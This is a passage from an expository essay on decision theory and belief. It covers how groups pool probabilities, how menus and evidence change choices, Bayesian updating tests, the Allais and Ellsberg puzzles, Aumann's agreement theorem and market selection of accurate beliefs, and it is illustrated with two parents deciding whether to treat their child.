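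Ann and Ben choose the drug if they use the ordinary average of their probabilities, but they wait if they use the geometric average. The geometric average is about 0.433, just below the treatment threshold of 4/9, so Wait is worth 0.640 and Drug 0.630.

Geometric averaging also has a drawback, which is that a group can overrule members who agree about both the outcomes and the probability that matters. Suppose a child's illness might be bacterial, viral or allergic. One parent assigns these causes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other assigns them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Both think there is a 10% chance of an allergy, but the geometric average of their beliefs puts it at 15%. If they share a utility function and an allergy treatment is worth giving only when the chance of an allergy is above 12%, each parent would refuse the treatment, but the group would give it.

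### Agreement that hides information

Even people who agree on a probability may be wrong to settle on it, because their combined evidence can support a different one. Suppose both parents start with a probability of 0.5 that the infection is bacterial, and then each notices a different symptom that is four times as likely if it is bacterial as if it isn't. Each parent's probability is now 0.8, and any average of the two is also 0.8. But if the symptoms are independent given the kind of infection, someone who knew about both would have odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

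Mongin describes a more extreme case. One ball in ten in an urn is white, and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. We then ask each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning none or two. Someone who has drawn a white ball will answer 0.1, because the number is even only if the other person drew white too. If both answer 0.1, both must have drawn white, so the number is certainly even and the right answer is 1, not the 0.1 they agree on.

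In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) call this complementary ignorance, a name they credit to a 2020 paper by Mongin and Marcus Pivato. It is a problem for the restricted Pareto condition of 2004 because both people give the even number the same probability. A bet on it therefore counts as a lottery, and the group has to accept their mistaken probability of 0.1.

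Geometric averaging gives the right answer for the urn if each state specifies both draws. The first person knows that she drew white, so she gives zero to every state in which she drew black, and the second does the same for his own draw. Only the state with two white balls is left, so it gets a probability of 1 after rescaling. The same method works for the two symptoms if each state specifies the child's symptoms as well as the kind of infection. Each parent then gives zero to the states without the symptom he or she saw, and the geometric average is 0.94 instead of 0.8. But the group must know each person's probabilities for these detailed states, and it could already work out from those probabilities what each person saw.

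It would be simpler for the members to exchange evidence before anyone averages. They may be able to do this just by telling each other their probabilities. If the two people at the urn do so, each can work out that the other drew white, and both will change their answer to 1. Mongin suspects that in more complicated cases people may have to keep announcing their revised probabilities to each other.

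Pivato and Tchouante conclude that no single theorem should determine both how a group values outcomes and what it believes. Weighing people's utilities is an ethical problem, while estimating probabilities depends on the evidence and on who has it. They therefore look for a Pareto condition that determines how the group values outcomes without constraining what it believes.

Pivato and Tchouante use events whose probabilities people nearly agree on even when they disagree about almost everything else. We may expect very different temperatures tomorrow, but if a thermometer could show enough decimal places, we would all put the probability that the last digit is even close to one half. The further along the digit, the closer our probabilities would be. Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to the limit of people's preferences as they bet on later and later digits. They prove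 that the group must then use a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but that it can form its belief in any way.

A second condition in their paper, on beliefs, applies the Pareto principle to acts with only two possible outcomes, which all members rank in the same order. If each member has a single belief, the group's belief must then be a weighted average of theirs. The urn example is also an objection to this condition, because two people who had each drawn a white ball would both rather bet on an odd number. But a group that rejects this condition can still keep the first one, and with it the weighted sum of its members' utilities.

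## Whether differing beliefs explain inconsistent choices in practice

In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a man who walks into an unfamiliar restaurant, where the waiter offers him salmon or steak. He orders the salmon. The waiter returns to say he forgot to mention the frog's legs and fried snails, and the man switches to steak. He doesn't want frog's legs or snails, but in his experience only good restaurants serve them, and he would trust a good restaurant to cook steak well.

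Suppose salmon is worth 0.5 to him whoever cooks it, while steak is worth 1 from a good cook and 0 from a bad one. The expected utility of steak is then his probability that the cook is good. Before he hears about the frog's legs, that probability is 0.4, so he prefers salmon. Afterwards it is 0.7, so he prefers steak. His utilities haven't changed, and his reversal has the same explanation as Ann's after the virus test.

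Someone who saw only the diner's orders might call him inconsistent. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) point out in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* that he violates Chernoff's condition, one of the weakest consistency conditions in economics. Under this condition, a person who takes one option and rejects another shouldn't switch to the rejected one when more options are added to the menu. Nobody who knew his reasons would think him irrational, but observers seldom know people's reasons, so it is hard to say how many real inconsistencies have an explanation like his.

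### Learning from the menu

The economist Amartya Sen added two examples. In one, a man invites a woman he has just met to have coffee, and she accepts. He then says that they could also smoke marijuana, and she decides to go home. In the other, a guest takes a pear from a tray that holds several pears and one apple. If there had been two apples, he would have taken an apple, but he thinks it rude to take the last one.

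Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish these cases by what each person cares about. The diner cares about the cook's skill and the woman cares about the man's character, and both use the menu as evidence. The guest cares about a feature of the menu itself. If a friend had already told the diner that the cook was excellent, he would have ordered steak from either menu. No news about the apple would make the guest take it while it was the only one. A change in belief therefore explains the diner's switch but not the guest's, because the guest isn't uncertain about anything.

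Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. We could remove the guest's inconsistency by listing "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept this method but think Sen's point still holds, since we have to know about the guest's manners before we can judge his choices.

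Learning from menus can also produce a cycle. In *Intransitive Choices Based on Transitive Preferences*, Kirchsteiger and Puppe (1996) imagine a lady who likes a good steak best, then frog's legs, then salmon, and a bad steak least. On three evenings in an unfamiliar city, she eats at three restaurants that each offer two dishes. She chooses salmon over steak at the first, frog's legs over salmon at the second, and steak over frog's legs at the third, because she trusts the steak only where the restaurant also serves frog's legs.

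Kirchsteiger and Puppe prove that beliefs can lead to a cycle even when they differ between menus by an arbitrarily small amount. Their result covers almost any way of choosing under uncertainty, as long as the person always takes a dish she is certain she prefers. If she maximises expected utility, however, such small differences can produce a cycle only among dishes she values almost equally, so she loses little whichever one she orders.

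*Contextual Inference in Markets* (Kamenica, 2008) applies the same idea to shopping. A buyer with stable preferences may use the range of products on sale to guess which one suits her. This could explain the compromise effect, in which people favour the middle option in a range, though researchers often take the effect as a sign that people lack stable preferences. Suppose a buyer will use a blender about as much as most people do, but doesn't know how powerful a blender most people need. If a shop sells models of 300, 600 and 900 watts, she may guess that the maker designed the 600-watt model for someone like her. If it sells only the two smaller ones, she has less evidence about which suits her and may buy the cheaper one.

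Kamenica gives a similar explanation for choice overload, in which a larger selection can put buyers off. A buyer who doesn't know which variety she would like has to pick at random. If the shop stocks only the most popular varieties, a random pick is more likely to suit her.

Firms can exploit these inferences. In Kamenica's model, a firm may sell an expensive product of needlessly high quality at a loss because it makes buyers think better of the firm's other products. A bad cook could put frog's legs on the menu for the same reason, so a diner who suspects this should infer less from seeing them there.

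These models show that learning could explain such choices, but not how often it does. *The Role of Inference in Context Effects* (1997) reports an experiment that measured where people thought the available products lay on a scale of price and quality, and used the answers to predict how the menu would affect their choices. Inference accounted for about two-thirds of the average effect for the products in the experiment.

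### Whether belief can explain any reversal

If we can explain any reversal by a change in belief, the theory rules nothing out. Kirchsteiger and Puppe raise a related problem about redescribing the lady's options. Her choices would no longer form a cycle if we treated steak at the first restaurant and steak at the third as different dishes. But the two steaks may have been equally good, and only her beliefs about them may have differed. An observer couldn't have known those beliefs before she chose. If we redescribe the dishes only because doing so makes her choices transitive, we have assumed what we set out to test.

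One reply is that Bayes' rule limits how beliefs can change. As with Ann's virus test, the diner's possible later beliefs must average out to his current one. Suppose he thinks there is a 40% chance that the waiter will mention frog's legs. If x is his probability of a good cook when the waiter says there is nothing else, then

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × x = 0.4

which gives x = 0.2. So if frog's legs raise his belief to 0.7, their absence must lower it to 0.2. He can't treat frog's legs as good news and their absence as no news at all.

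If salmon were worth only 0.3 to him, he would at first prefer steak, which is worth 0.4, but should switch to salmon on hearing that there was nothing else. He also couldn't expect to hear of frog's legs more than about 57% of the time (0.4/0.7), even if their absence lowered his belief to zero.

His beliefs also imply that good cooks offer frog's legs 70% of the time and bad cooks 20%. If real restaurants didn't match these figures, that would show only that he was mistaken about restaurants. The averaging rule applies to his own expectations, which an observer may not know.

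A laboratory experiment tests a theory together with the subjects' assumptions about how the experiment works. Shmaya and Yariv (2016) show in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* that if we allow any assumptions, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating, including behaviour that looks overconfident or stubborn. For example, a subject who ignores strong evidence may doubt that the experimenter produced it as described. Shmaya and Yariv also find that updating has testable consequences if the experiment restricts what subjects can assume, which researchers can plausibly do by generating the information during the session.

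According to *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026), Shmaya and Yariv's condition is that the earlier belief must lie inside the range of possible later ones. The diner's earlier belief of 0.4 meets this condition because it lies between his possible later beliefs of 0.2 and 0.7. The condition would fail if every possible menu raised his belief.

To apply this condition, we need to know all the beliefs he might have reached. If we know only the ones he did reach, he can say he expected other menus that never turned up. Noor and Yang cite a 2025 result by Molavi for when we also know how often each later belief occurs. In that case, someone who may be wrong about how the evidence arises can still count as Bayesian, unless on average he later gives some probability to things he had ruled out at the start. Bohren and Hauser also ask people beforehand what they expect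 to believe later.

Noor and Yang think that researchers who explain away a violation of Bayes' rule should have to give a plausible story about what the person believed and test what else that story implies. Their own story is about distrust. Suppose a relative who needs money texts to ask for it two-thirds of the time, and one who doesn't need it asks a third of the time. For an acquaintance, the figures are 0.0002 and 0.0001. Either request is twice as likely if the sender needs money. A recipient who completely trusts these figures, and initially thinks there is a one-half probability that the sender needs money, will raise it to two-thirds in both cases.

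Suppose the reader allows a 1% chance that her messages come from a scammer, who would ask for money whatever the truth. A request from the relative still raises her probability that the sender needs money to about 0.66. A request from the acquaintance leaves it at about 0.50, because a real one would be so rare that she suspects a scam. If distrust is the right explanation, people should react less to rare messages than to common ones, even when both favour the same conclusion by the same ratio. Noor and Yang describe an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they were not fully confident about how their information arose.

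### How much beliefs should move

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) develops a test that uses only the series of probabilities a person assigns to an event over time. If π is her probability, her uncertainty is π(1 − π), which is highest when π is one half, and her movement is the sum of the squared changes in π. If she is a Bayesian whose expectations about the evidence are correct, her movement must on average equal the reduction in her uncertainty.

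The diner starts with an uncertainty of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The longer menu produces a movement of 0.3² = 0.09 and leaves an uncertainty of 0.21. The shorter menu produces a movement of 0.2² = 0.04 and leaves an uncertainty of 0.16. If he sees the longer menu 40% of the time, his average movement is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.06. His average uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.24 to 0.18.

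The two are equal because of the averaging rule. If a belief changes from π to π′, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(2π − 1)(π − π′)

This is zero on average if the average value of π′ is π.

Suppose instead that the diner's belief keeps moving from 0.4 to 0.7 and back. Each round trip adds 0.18 to his total movement and leaves his uncertainty unchanged. If he will eventually learn the truth, his total movement should average only 0.24, which is his initial uncertainty. However, a single series of beliefs is seldom enough to show that a person isn't updating as a Bayesian. A Bayesian who starts at one half has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69, which would take about fifteen round trips.

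Augenblick and Rabin therefore applied the test to large datasets. Brown and Chan later applied it to the wage expectations of a nationally representative sample in *How Much Can I Make?* (2025). The last column of the table gives the ratio of average movement to average reduction in uncertainty, which should be 1.

| Study | Whose beliefs | Sample | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and Rabin | volunteers forecasting world events | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
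| Augenblick and Rabin | an algorithm forecasting baseball games | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Augenblick and Rabin | prices on the sports betting market Betfair | 286,257 events | 1.05 |
| Brown and Chan | people forecasting their own wages | national survey | 5.18 |

The volunteers changed their minds about 20% more than they should have, given how much they learned. Those who changed their minds too much about one event tended to do so about others, which suggests a lasting trait. The organisers paid them for taking part, not for accuracy, so forecasters with more at stake might have done better. On the betting market, price movement nearly equalled the reduction in uncertainty once Augenblick and Rabin had removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

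The figure for wages is far larger, but harder to interpret. Since a wage can take many values, we need to know how uncertain people are about it before we can judge whether their beliefs move too much. Errors in people's answers also look like movement, although Brown and Chan's simulations suggest that errors alone are unlikely to explain the result. Brown and Chan also found that people revise their expectations more after an offer that is better than they expected.

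Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Frog's legs are probably weak evidence about how well a cook grills steak. Suppose they should have raised the diner's belief only from 0.4 to 0.45, so that he should have kept the salmon. His switch to steak would still come from a change in belief, but a larger change than a classical agent would make.

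### Choices that no single belief fits

Belief offers much less help with Allais's puzzle. Many people take a certain $2,400 over a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, but take the gamble once tickets 35 to 100, which had paid $2,400 either way, pay nothing. If we set the utility of nothing to 0, their first choice implies that

u($2,400) > 0.33 · u($2,500) + 0.66 · u($2,400)

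Subtracting 0.66 · u($2,400) from both sides gives 0.34 · u($2,400) > 0.33 · u($2,500). The second choice implies the reverse, that 0.33 · u($2,500) > 0.34 · u($2,400).

Distrust of the stated probabilities can't explain these choices, because no single belief about the tickets fits both. Suppose someone thinks ticket 1 has probability a, and tickets 2 to 34 together have probability b. Her first choice implies that (a + b) · u($2,400) is greater than b · u($2,500), and her second implies the reverse. She would have to change her belief between the two choices, and unlike the diner, she has learned nothing that would justify doing so. People who make these choices sometimes say they would regret giving up a certain $2,400 and then winning nothing. We can preserve expected utility by including this regret in the outcomes, but then we are explaining the choices by what people value rather than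 what they believe.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 puzzle concerns unknown probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball. People choose between $100 if it is red and $100 if it is black, and many choose red. They then choose between $100 if it is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow, and many of the same people choose black or yellow.

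If each person had a single belief p and wanted only the money, the first choice would imply that

p(red) > p(black)

Probability is additive, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, means that if two events can't both happen, the probability that one of them does is the sum of their probabilities. So the second choice implies that

p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow)

and therefore that p(black) > p(red), which contradicts the first choice.

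State-dependent utility doesn't explain these choices either. If $100 were worth more to someone when the ball was black, we would multiply each probability by the value of the prize for that colour. The yellow terms would still cancel and leave the same contradiction.

Two different beliefs could fit the choices, however. Suppose a player suspects that the experimenter stocks the urn to make her lose. When offered a bet on black, she expects few black balls, and when offered a bet on red or yellow, she expects few yellow ones. She would then make both of Ellsberg's choices. Like the diner, she treats the offer as evidence. But we can remove her grounds for suspicion by filling the urn before anyone chooses the bets and settling both bets with the same draw.

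If she still makes both choices, her beliefs can explain them only if we give up the assumption that she has a single belief. If she instead has a set of beliefs in which the probability of black ranges from 0 to two-thirds, ranking bets by their lowest expected utility favours both of the popular choices.

### Whether people act on the beliefs they report

If differences in belief explain many differences in conduct, then people's stated beliefs should help predict what they do. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) surveyed a large panel of wealthy customers of the investment company Vanguard and matched their answers with their accounts. Investors who expected higher returns held more stocks, but the effect was small. An investor who expected stocks to return one percentage point more over the next year held, on average, about 0.7 percentage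 points more of her portfolio in stocks.

A standard textbook formula implies a much larger effect. It sets the share of a portfolio in stocks equal to their expected extra return divided by the product of the investor's risk aversion and the variance of returns. If stocks have a volatility of 20% a year and the investor's risk aversion is 4, an extra percentage point of expected return should raise the share by 0.01/(4 × 0.04), or about 6 percentage points.

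The effect was stronger among investors who traded often, paid attention to their accounts and were confident in their forecasts. A change in an investor's beliefs didn't predict when she would trade, but if she did trade, it predicted whether she would buy or sell and how much. This suggests that many investors go for long periods without acting on their beliefs, much as Bewley's agent stays with the status quo. Careless answers may also make the effect look smaller than it is, because an investor's reported forecast may differ from the one she acts on.

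The same gap appears in laboratory experiments, where inattention to an account can't explain it. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, note that participants choose the best action given their stated beliefs less often than plausible rates of error would suggest. They test whether this is because people are unsure of their beliefs, using a model in which people sample from a range of beliefs. A person might then report one belief and act on another. If so, a single stated probability summarizes her beliefs poorly, and an observer who relied on it would judge her inconsistent more often than she is.

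Survey experiments offer a more direct test, because researchers can change a belief and see whether preferences follow. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) gave randomly chosen Americans facts about income inequality, economic growth under different top tax rates, and how few estates pay the estate tax. About 4,000 people took part in the main experiment. Those who received the information became much more likely to call inequality a serious problem, but their views on income tax and help for the poor hardly changed.

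The estate tax was an exception. Learning how few estates pay it more than doubled support for the tax, and the effect was still there a month later. Many opponents had apparently opposed the tax because they thought it would fall on far more families than it does. But the experiment measured stated support rather than votes, and a month is a short time to test whether a change in political opinion lasts.

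Differing beliefs may also explain some of the disagreement about the other policies. Kuziemko and colleagues attribute the small effects partly to a lack of trust in government. Someone may accept every figure about inequality and still oppose higher taxes because she expects the government to waste the money. That expectation is also a belief, and the experiment did not address it.

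## Whether experience removes the conflict

Many Americans changed their minds about the estate tax after learning one fact. If evidence always worked like this, more of it would end conflicts that come from differing beliefs, including Ann and Ben's. Several theorems give conditions under which shared evidence, or just talking, leads people to the same beliefs. Where beliefs still differ, people who act on inaccurate beliefs may lose their money to those whose beliefs are more accurate.

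### Watching the same evidence

Suppose Ann and Ben repeat the virus test on their child, and the tests' errors are independent. Each negative result multiplies both parents' odds of a bacterial infection by 0.91/0.16, or about 5.7. Ann's odds started at 28/3 times Ben's, and that ratio stays the same however many tests they do. Their probabilities still converge, because both approach 1. After three negative results, Ann's is 0.998 and Ben's is 0.98.

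The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. It applies to two people, such as Ann and Ben, who have different priors, watch the same endless series of observations and update by Bayes' rule. Their forecasts merge if the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks towards zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out when they can be certain that this will happen. Ben can be certain if he gives zero probability to every event to which Ann gives zero probability. If the reverse is also true, Ann can be certain too.

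This condition can fail even when neither person rules out any finite record of cases. Suppose a clinic sees a series of children with these symptoms, and a laboratory later identifies each infection. Ann is certain that each child has a 0.7 chance of a bacterial infection, independently of the others, and Ben is certain that the chance is 0.2. Both accept that any finite record is possible, even a hundred bacterial infections in a row. But Ann is sure that the share of bacterial infections will settle at 70%, and Ben is sure that it will settle at 20%. Each gives zero probability to what the other is sure of, so the theorem doesn't apply, and no number of cases would change either forecast.

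Experience can remove the conflict if each parent has a little doubt. Suppose both think the chance that a case is bacterial is 0.2, 0.6 or 0.7. Ann favours 0.7 and Ben favours 0.2, and each gives a probability of 0.8 to the favoured figure and 0.1 to each of the others. Ann's forecast for the next child is then 0.64 and Ben's is 0.29. After ten cases, six of them bacterial, her forecast is 0.69 and his is 0.60, so both would give the next child the drug.

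The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement will take, and it applies only to forecasts of what the two people will observe. Suppose a test is right 90% of the time for either kind of infection, but Ben is sure that the manufacturer swapped the labels. If nine in ten of the child's results are positive for a virus, Ann will conclude that the child has a virus, and Ben will conclude that the infection is bacterial. Both will expect about nine in ten later results to be positive too, but they will want different treatments.

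### Telling each other what they think

People can also learn from each other's opinions. Something is common knowledge between Ann and Ben if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. If they tell each other their probabilities and trust each other, those probabilities become common knowledge. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal, even if they have quite different information.

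Each parent's information sorts the possible states into groups. Ann can tell which of her groups contains the true state, but not which state in that group is the true one. The proof uses the smallest set of states that contains the true one and can be divided into whole groups of Ann's and also into whole groups of Ben's. If it is common knowledge that Ann's probability of a bacterial infection is 0.7, she must have that probability in every one of her groups within the set. The probability of a bacterial infection given the whole set is an average over those groups, so it is also 0.7. If Ben's probability is common knowledge too, the same reasoning shows that it equals the probability given the whole set. The parents share a prior, so that probability is the same for both, and Ben's must also be 0.7.

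Two parents can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as an example adapted from Aumann shows. Suppose there are four equally likely cases, and the infection is bacterial in the first and the fourth. Ann can tell only whether the case is one of the first two or one of the last two. Ben can tell only whether it is the fourth. If it is the first, Ann's probability is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3, on opposite sides of the treatment threshold of 4/9. Each can work out the other's probability. But Ben thinks it might be the third case, in which Ann couldn't tell whether his probability was 1/3 or 1, so he doesn't know that she knows his probability.

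Now suppose Ben says "one third", which rules out the fourth case. Ann replies that her figure is still one half. She would have said zero in the third case, so Ben can rule that out too, and his probability rises to one half. Both parents now want to give the drug, although neither has mentioned any evidence.

Once Ann and Ben had discussed their original figures of 0.7 and 0.2, those figures would be common knowledge. The theorem then implies that they can't both be classical agents who trust each other's reasoning and started with the same prior. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly, which might count against the assumption of a shared prior. He didn't think this was conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic bias in handling evidence.

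### Trading on news

If disagreement is hard to sustain in conversation, it should also be hard to sustain in a bet. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, give an example with two traders who share a prior. We can take it to be about whether a harvest will be good or bad. There are five possible crop reports, and each trader learns only part of what the report says.

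| Report | Probability of this report and a good harvest | Probability of this report and a bad harvest | First trader learns | Second trader learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Somebody proposes a bet in which the second trader pays the first $1 if the harvest is good, and the first pays the second $1 if it is bad. If the true report is number 3, the first trader thinks a good harvest has a probability of 2/3, and the second thinks a bad harvest has the same probability, so both are tempted to accept.

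But each should ask why the other would accept. The second trader would refuse if he saw report 1, which makes a good harvest 80% likely. So if the first trader has learned "1 or 2" and the second accepts, the report must be 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse. She should also refuse if she sees report 5. So if the second trader has learned "4 or 5" and she accepts, he can infer that the report is 4, which is bad for him. That leaves only report 3, which makes good and bad harvests equally likely. Neither trader can expect to gain, and anyone slightly averse to risk will decline.

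Milgrom and Stokey prove this in general. Suppose risk-averse traders have already made every trade that all of them wanted, and then receive private information. If it is common knowledge that a further trade is possible and that everyone is willing to make it, nobody can gain from it. Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke about not wanting to join any club that would have him. The theorem offers another explanation for why people seldom bet with each other, which Bewley attributed to gaps in their preferences.

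The traders only have to agree on how likely each report is if the harvest is good and if it is bad, so their priors about the harvest can differ. Ann and Ben's different priors therefore still give them a reason to buy the bookmaker's tickets before any news arrives. The theorem implies that once they have made all such bets, a test result that they interpret in the same way gives them no reason to make more.

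### Whether rational people must share a prior

John Harsanyi argued that differences in people's probabilities should come only from differences in their information. If he was right, Ann and Ben could end their conflict by pooling everything they have ever learned, but if rational people may have different priors, the conflict might remain after they did so.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept personal utilities but are reluctant to accept personal probabilities, when Savage derived both separately for each person. One possible answer is that beliefs, unlike utilities, can be mistaken about the facts. That is a reason to revise a belief when evidence arrives, but it doesn't determine what anyone should believe beforehand.

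In 1998 the economist Faruk Gul criticised Aumann's use of the common prior assumption. The argument for a common prior imagines a time before anybody had any information, but in many situations that economists study there was no such time, and the prior is only a way to describe what people believe now. Aumann replied the same year. Game theorists have also found conditions on people's present beliefs that are equivalent to having a common prior. Roughly, people have a common prior if it can't be common knowledge that they disagree about the expected value of any quantity. These conditions give the assumption a meaning without an imaginary past, but Ann and Ben don't meet them because they disagree openly.

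*Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, defends the common prior assumption and says most intellectuals are surprised by how often theory counts against disagreement. One argument for the assumption concerns where priors come from. If Ann thinks she would have had Ben's prior had she grown up in his family, and that her upbringing has no bearing on the facts about bacteria, she seems to have no reason to trust her own prior more than his. This gives both of them good reason to be less confident, but it doesn't determine which prior they should adopt.

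Rationality alone doesn't seem to require a shared prior. Savage's axioms, Dutch books and the argument from accuracy all apply to one person at a time, and none favours Ann's belief over Ben's. But dropping the assumption of a shared prior doesn't make every disagreement permanent. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects the idea that "anything can happen" without it. Blackwell and Dubins, for example, needed only that people not rule out what others think possible.

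### Betting against each other

Experience can also affect people who never change their minds. Suppose Ann and Ben always put the chance that a patient at the clinic has a bacterial infection at 0.7 and 0.2, respectively, and the true chance is 0.6. They start with $100 each. Before the laboratory identifies each infection, Ann stakes 70% of her money on bacterial and 30% on viral, while Ben stakes 20% and 80%. They then divide the pot in proportion to what each staked on the right answer.

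In the first round, they stake $90 on bacterial and $110 on viral. If the infection is bacterial, Ann gets 70/90 of the $200, or about $156, and Ben gets $44. If it is viral, Ann gets $55 and Ben gets $145. In every round, a bacterial infection multiplies the ratio of Ben's wealth to Ann's by 0.2/0.7, and a viral one multiplies it by 0.8/0.3. Since 60% of infections are bacterial in the long run, the geometric average of these factors is

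(0.2/0.7)^0.6 × (0.8/0.3)^0.4 ≈ 0.70

After ten typical rounds, six bacterial and four viral, the ratio is under 3% of what it was. Ann has about $195 and Ben has about $5. Across all possible runs, Ben has a 17% chance of being ahead after ten rounds and less than a 1% chance after fifty.

This is a simpler version of an example in Blume and Easley (2008), *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, where traders also spend a fixed share of their wealth each round. Classical agents with logarithmic utility for money would stake it in proportion to their beliefs, as Ann and Ben do. Each trader has a handicap that depends on how far her belief q is from the truth:

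I(q) = 0.6 · log(0.6/q) + 0.4 · log(0.4/(1 − q))

This quantity, called relative entropy, is zero only if q is 0.6. It is about 0.023 for Ann and 0.382 for Ben. The logarithm of Ben's relative wealth falls by the difference, 0.359, each round on average.

Shares of wealth change exactly as a Bayesian's probabilities would. Suppose an onlooker thinks the chance that an infection is bacterial is either 0.7 or 0.2, and considers the two equally likely. After one bacterial infection, her probabilities for them are 0.78 and 0.22, which are also Ann's and Ben's shares of the $200. The fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the next infection is bacterial is the average of the parents' beliefs, weighted by wealth. It rises from 45 cents to 59 cents after a bacterial infection, just as the onlooker's forecast does. Critch and Russell's weights for joint decisions shift in the same way.

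However, the price passes the true value of 60 cents when Ann owns 80% of the money, and continues towards 70 cents as she wins the rest. According to *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), the market is in the long run only as well informed as its fittest trader. If two traders are equally fit, the price may not settle at all. For example, someone who put the chance at about 0.494 would have the same handicap as Ann, and if the two bet against each other, the price would keep swinging between their figures.

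### When mistaken traders keep their money

These results extend to complete markets, in which traders can buy a ticket on every possible state. A trader survives if her consumption doesn't dwindle to nothing. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reports that Alvaro Sandroni found in 2000 that, in one such market, if all traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive. Blume and Easley showed in 2006 that the same is true of any complete market in which total resources stay within fixed limits.

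A bettor with less accurate beliefs can still end up richer if she saves more. Suppose Ida joins the betting and knows that the true chance is 0.6. If she and Ann save the same share of their wealth, Ann's wealth relative to Ida's shrinks by about 2% in a typical round. But if Ann saves 98% of her wealth each round and Ida saves 95%, Ann will end up with nearly all the wealth.

Learning helps too, but slowly. Suppose Jack starts by considering every chance between 0 and 1 equally likely and learns from each case. The table shows each person's wealth as a percentage of Ida's if all four start with the same amount and save equally.

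| | After 10 typical rounds | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, certain of 0.7 | 80% | 10% | almost nothing |
| Ben, certain of 0.2 | 2% | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Jack, who learns | 36% | 12% | 4% |

For roughly the first ninety rounds, Jack is behind Ann, who never learns anything. His forecasts approach the truth, but he keeps losing a little to Ida, who knew it from the start. Blume and Easley describe a similar result for Bayesians who all eventually learn the truth. Those who have to estimate more quantities learn more slowly, which is enough to drive them out of the market.

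J. Bradford DeLong and three co-authors argued in 1991 that overconfident traders could survive as a group, because a lucky few would get rich enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley reply that the argument assumes infinitely many traders before considering the long run. In their own example, the overconfident traders' share of wealth eventually falls towards zero in any finite group.

Mistaken traders can win if the market is incomplete. In another example from Blume and Easley, two traders can save only by buying one asset. It doubles their money each period, but one of them always expects it to triple. They share a utility function that leads them to save more when they expect a higher return. The trader who is right saves a quarter of her wealth each period, and the optimist saves three eighths. Both earn the same return, so after ten periods she has less than 2% of their combined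 wealth. She would bet against his forecast, but the market offers no way to do so.

*Market Selection with Differential Financial Constraints* (Guerdjikova and Quiggin, 2019) studies markets in which some traders can use fewer assets than others, and finds that these limits affect prices and who holds what. Limits on betting may also be desirable, even though Ben agreed to every bet that ruined him. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a welfare standard for people with different beliefs, under which some restrictions on trade are an improvement.

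### What results reward

The betting supports part of the claim that expected utility is what meets the real world. Ann's and Ben's beliefs affected their wealth only through the stakes they chose, and those stakes maximised each parent's expected utility. But Ben's expected utility, calculated from his own belief, explains only why he placed his bets. He lost his money because the true chance was far from his forecast.

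Results of this kind show selection for accurate beliefs, not for any particular utility function. Suppose the child's grandmother agrees with Ann's forecast of 0.7 and saves as much as Ann does. If they place the same bets, they will always win and lose together, so betting could not settle their disagreement about side effects. In the complete markets that Blume and Easley describe, where total resources stay within limits, a trader's attitude to risk doesn't affect whether she survives.

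The utility function can matter in other economies. If total resources grow quickly, a trader with worse beliefs may take over because her utility function makes her more willing to put off spending. But surviving is different from getting what one wants. The well-informed trader in the incomplete market lost her share of the wealth because she preferred to spend more of it early, which was the right decision given her utility function and what she could buy.

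Ann and Ben have one sick child, and a single case is weak evidence about whose belief is better. A bacterial infection would favour Ann's forecast by 3.5 to 1. But there is a 40% chance that the infection is viral, which would favour Ben's forecast by about 2.7 to 1, even though Ann's is closer to the truth. They may not find out which it was, since a child who recovers after taking an antibiotic might have recovered from a virus anyway. A doctor who treats hundreds of these children and sees the laboratory reports gets much better feedback, and so has less excuse for keeping a forecast like Ben's.
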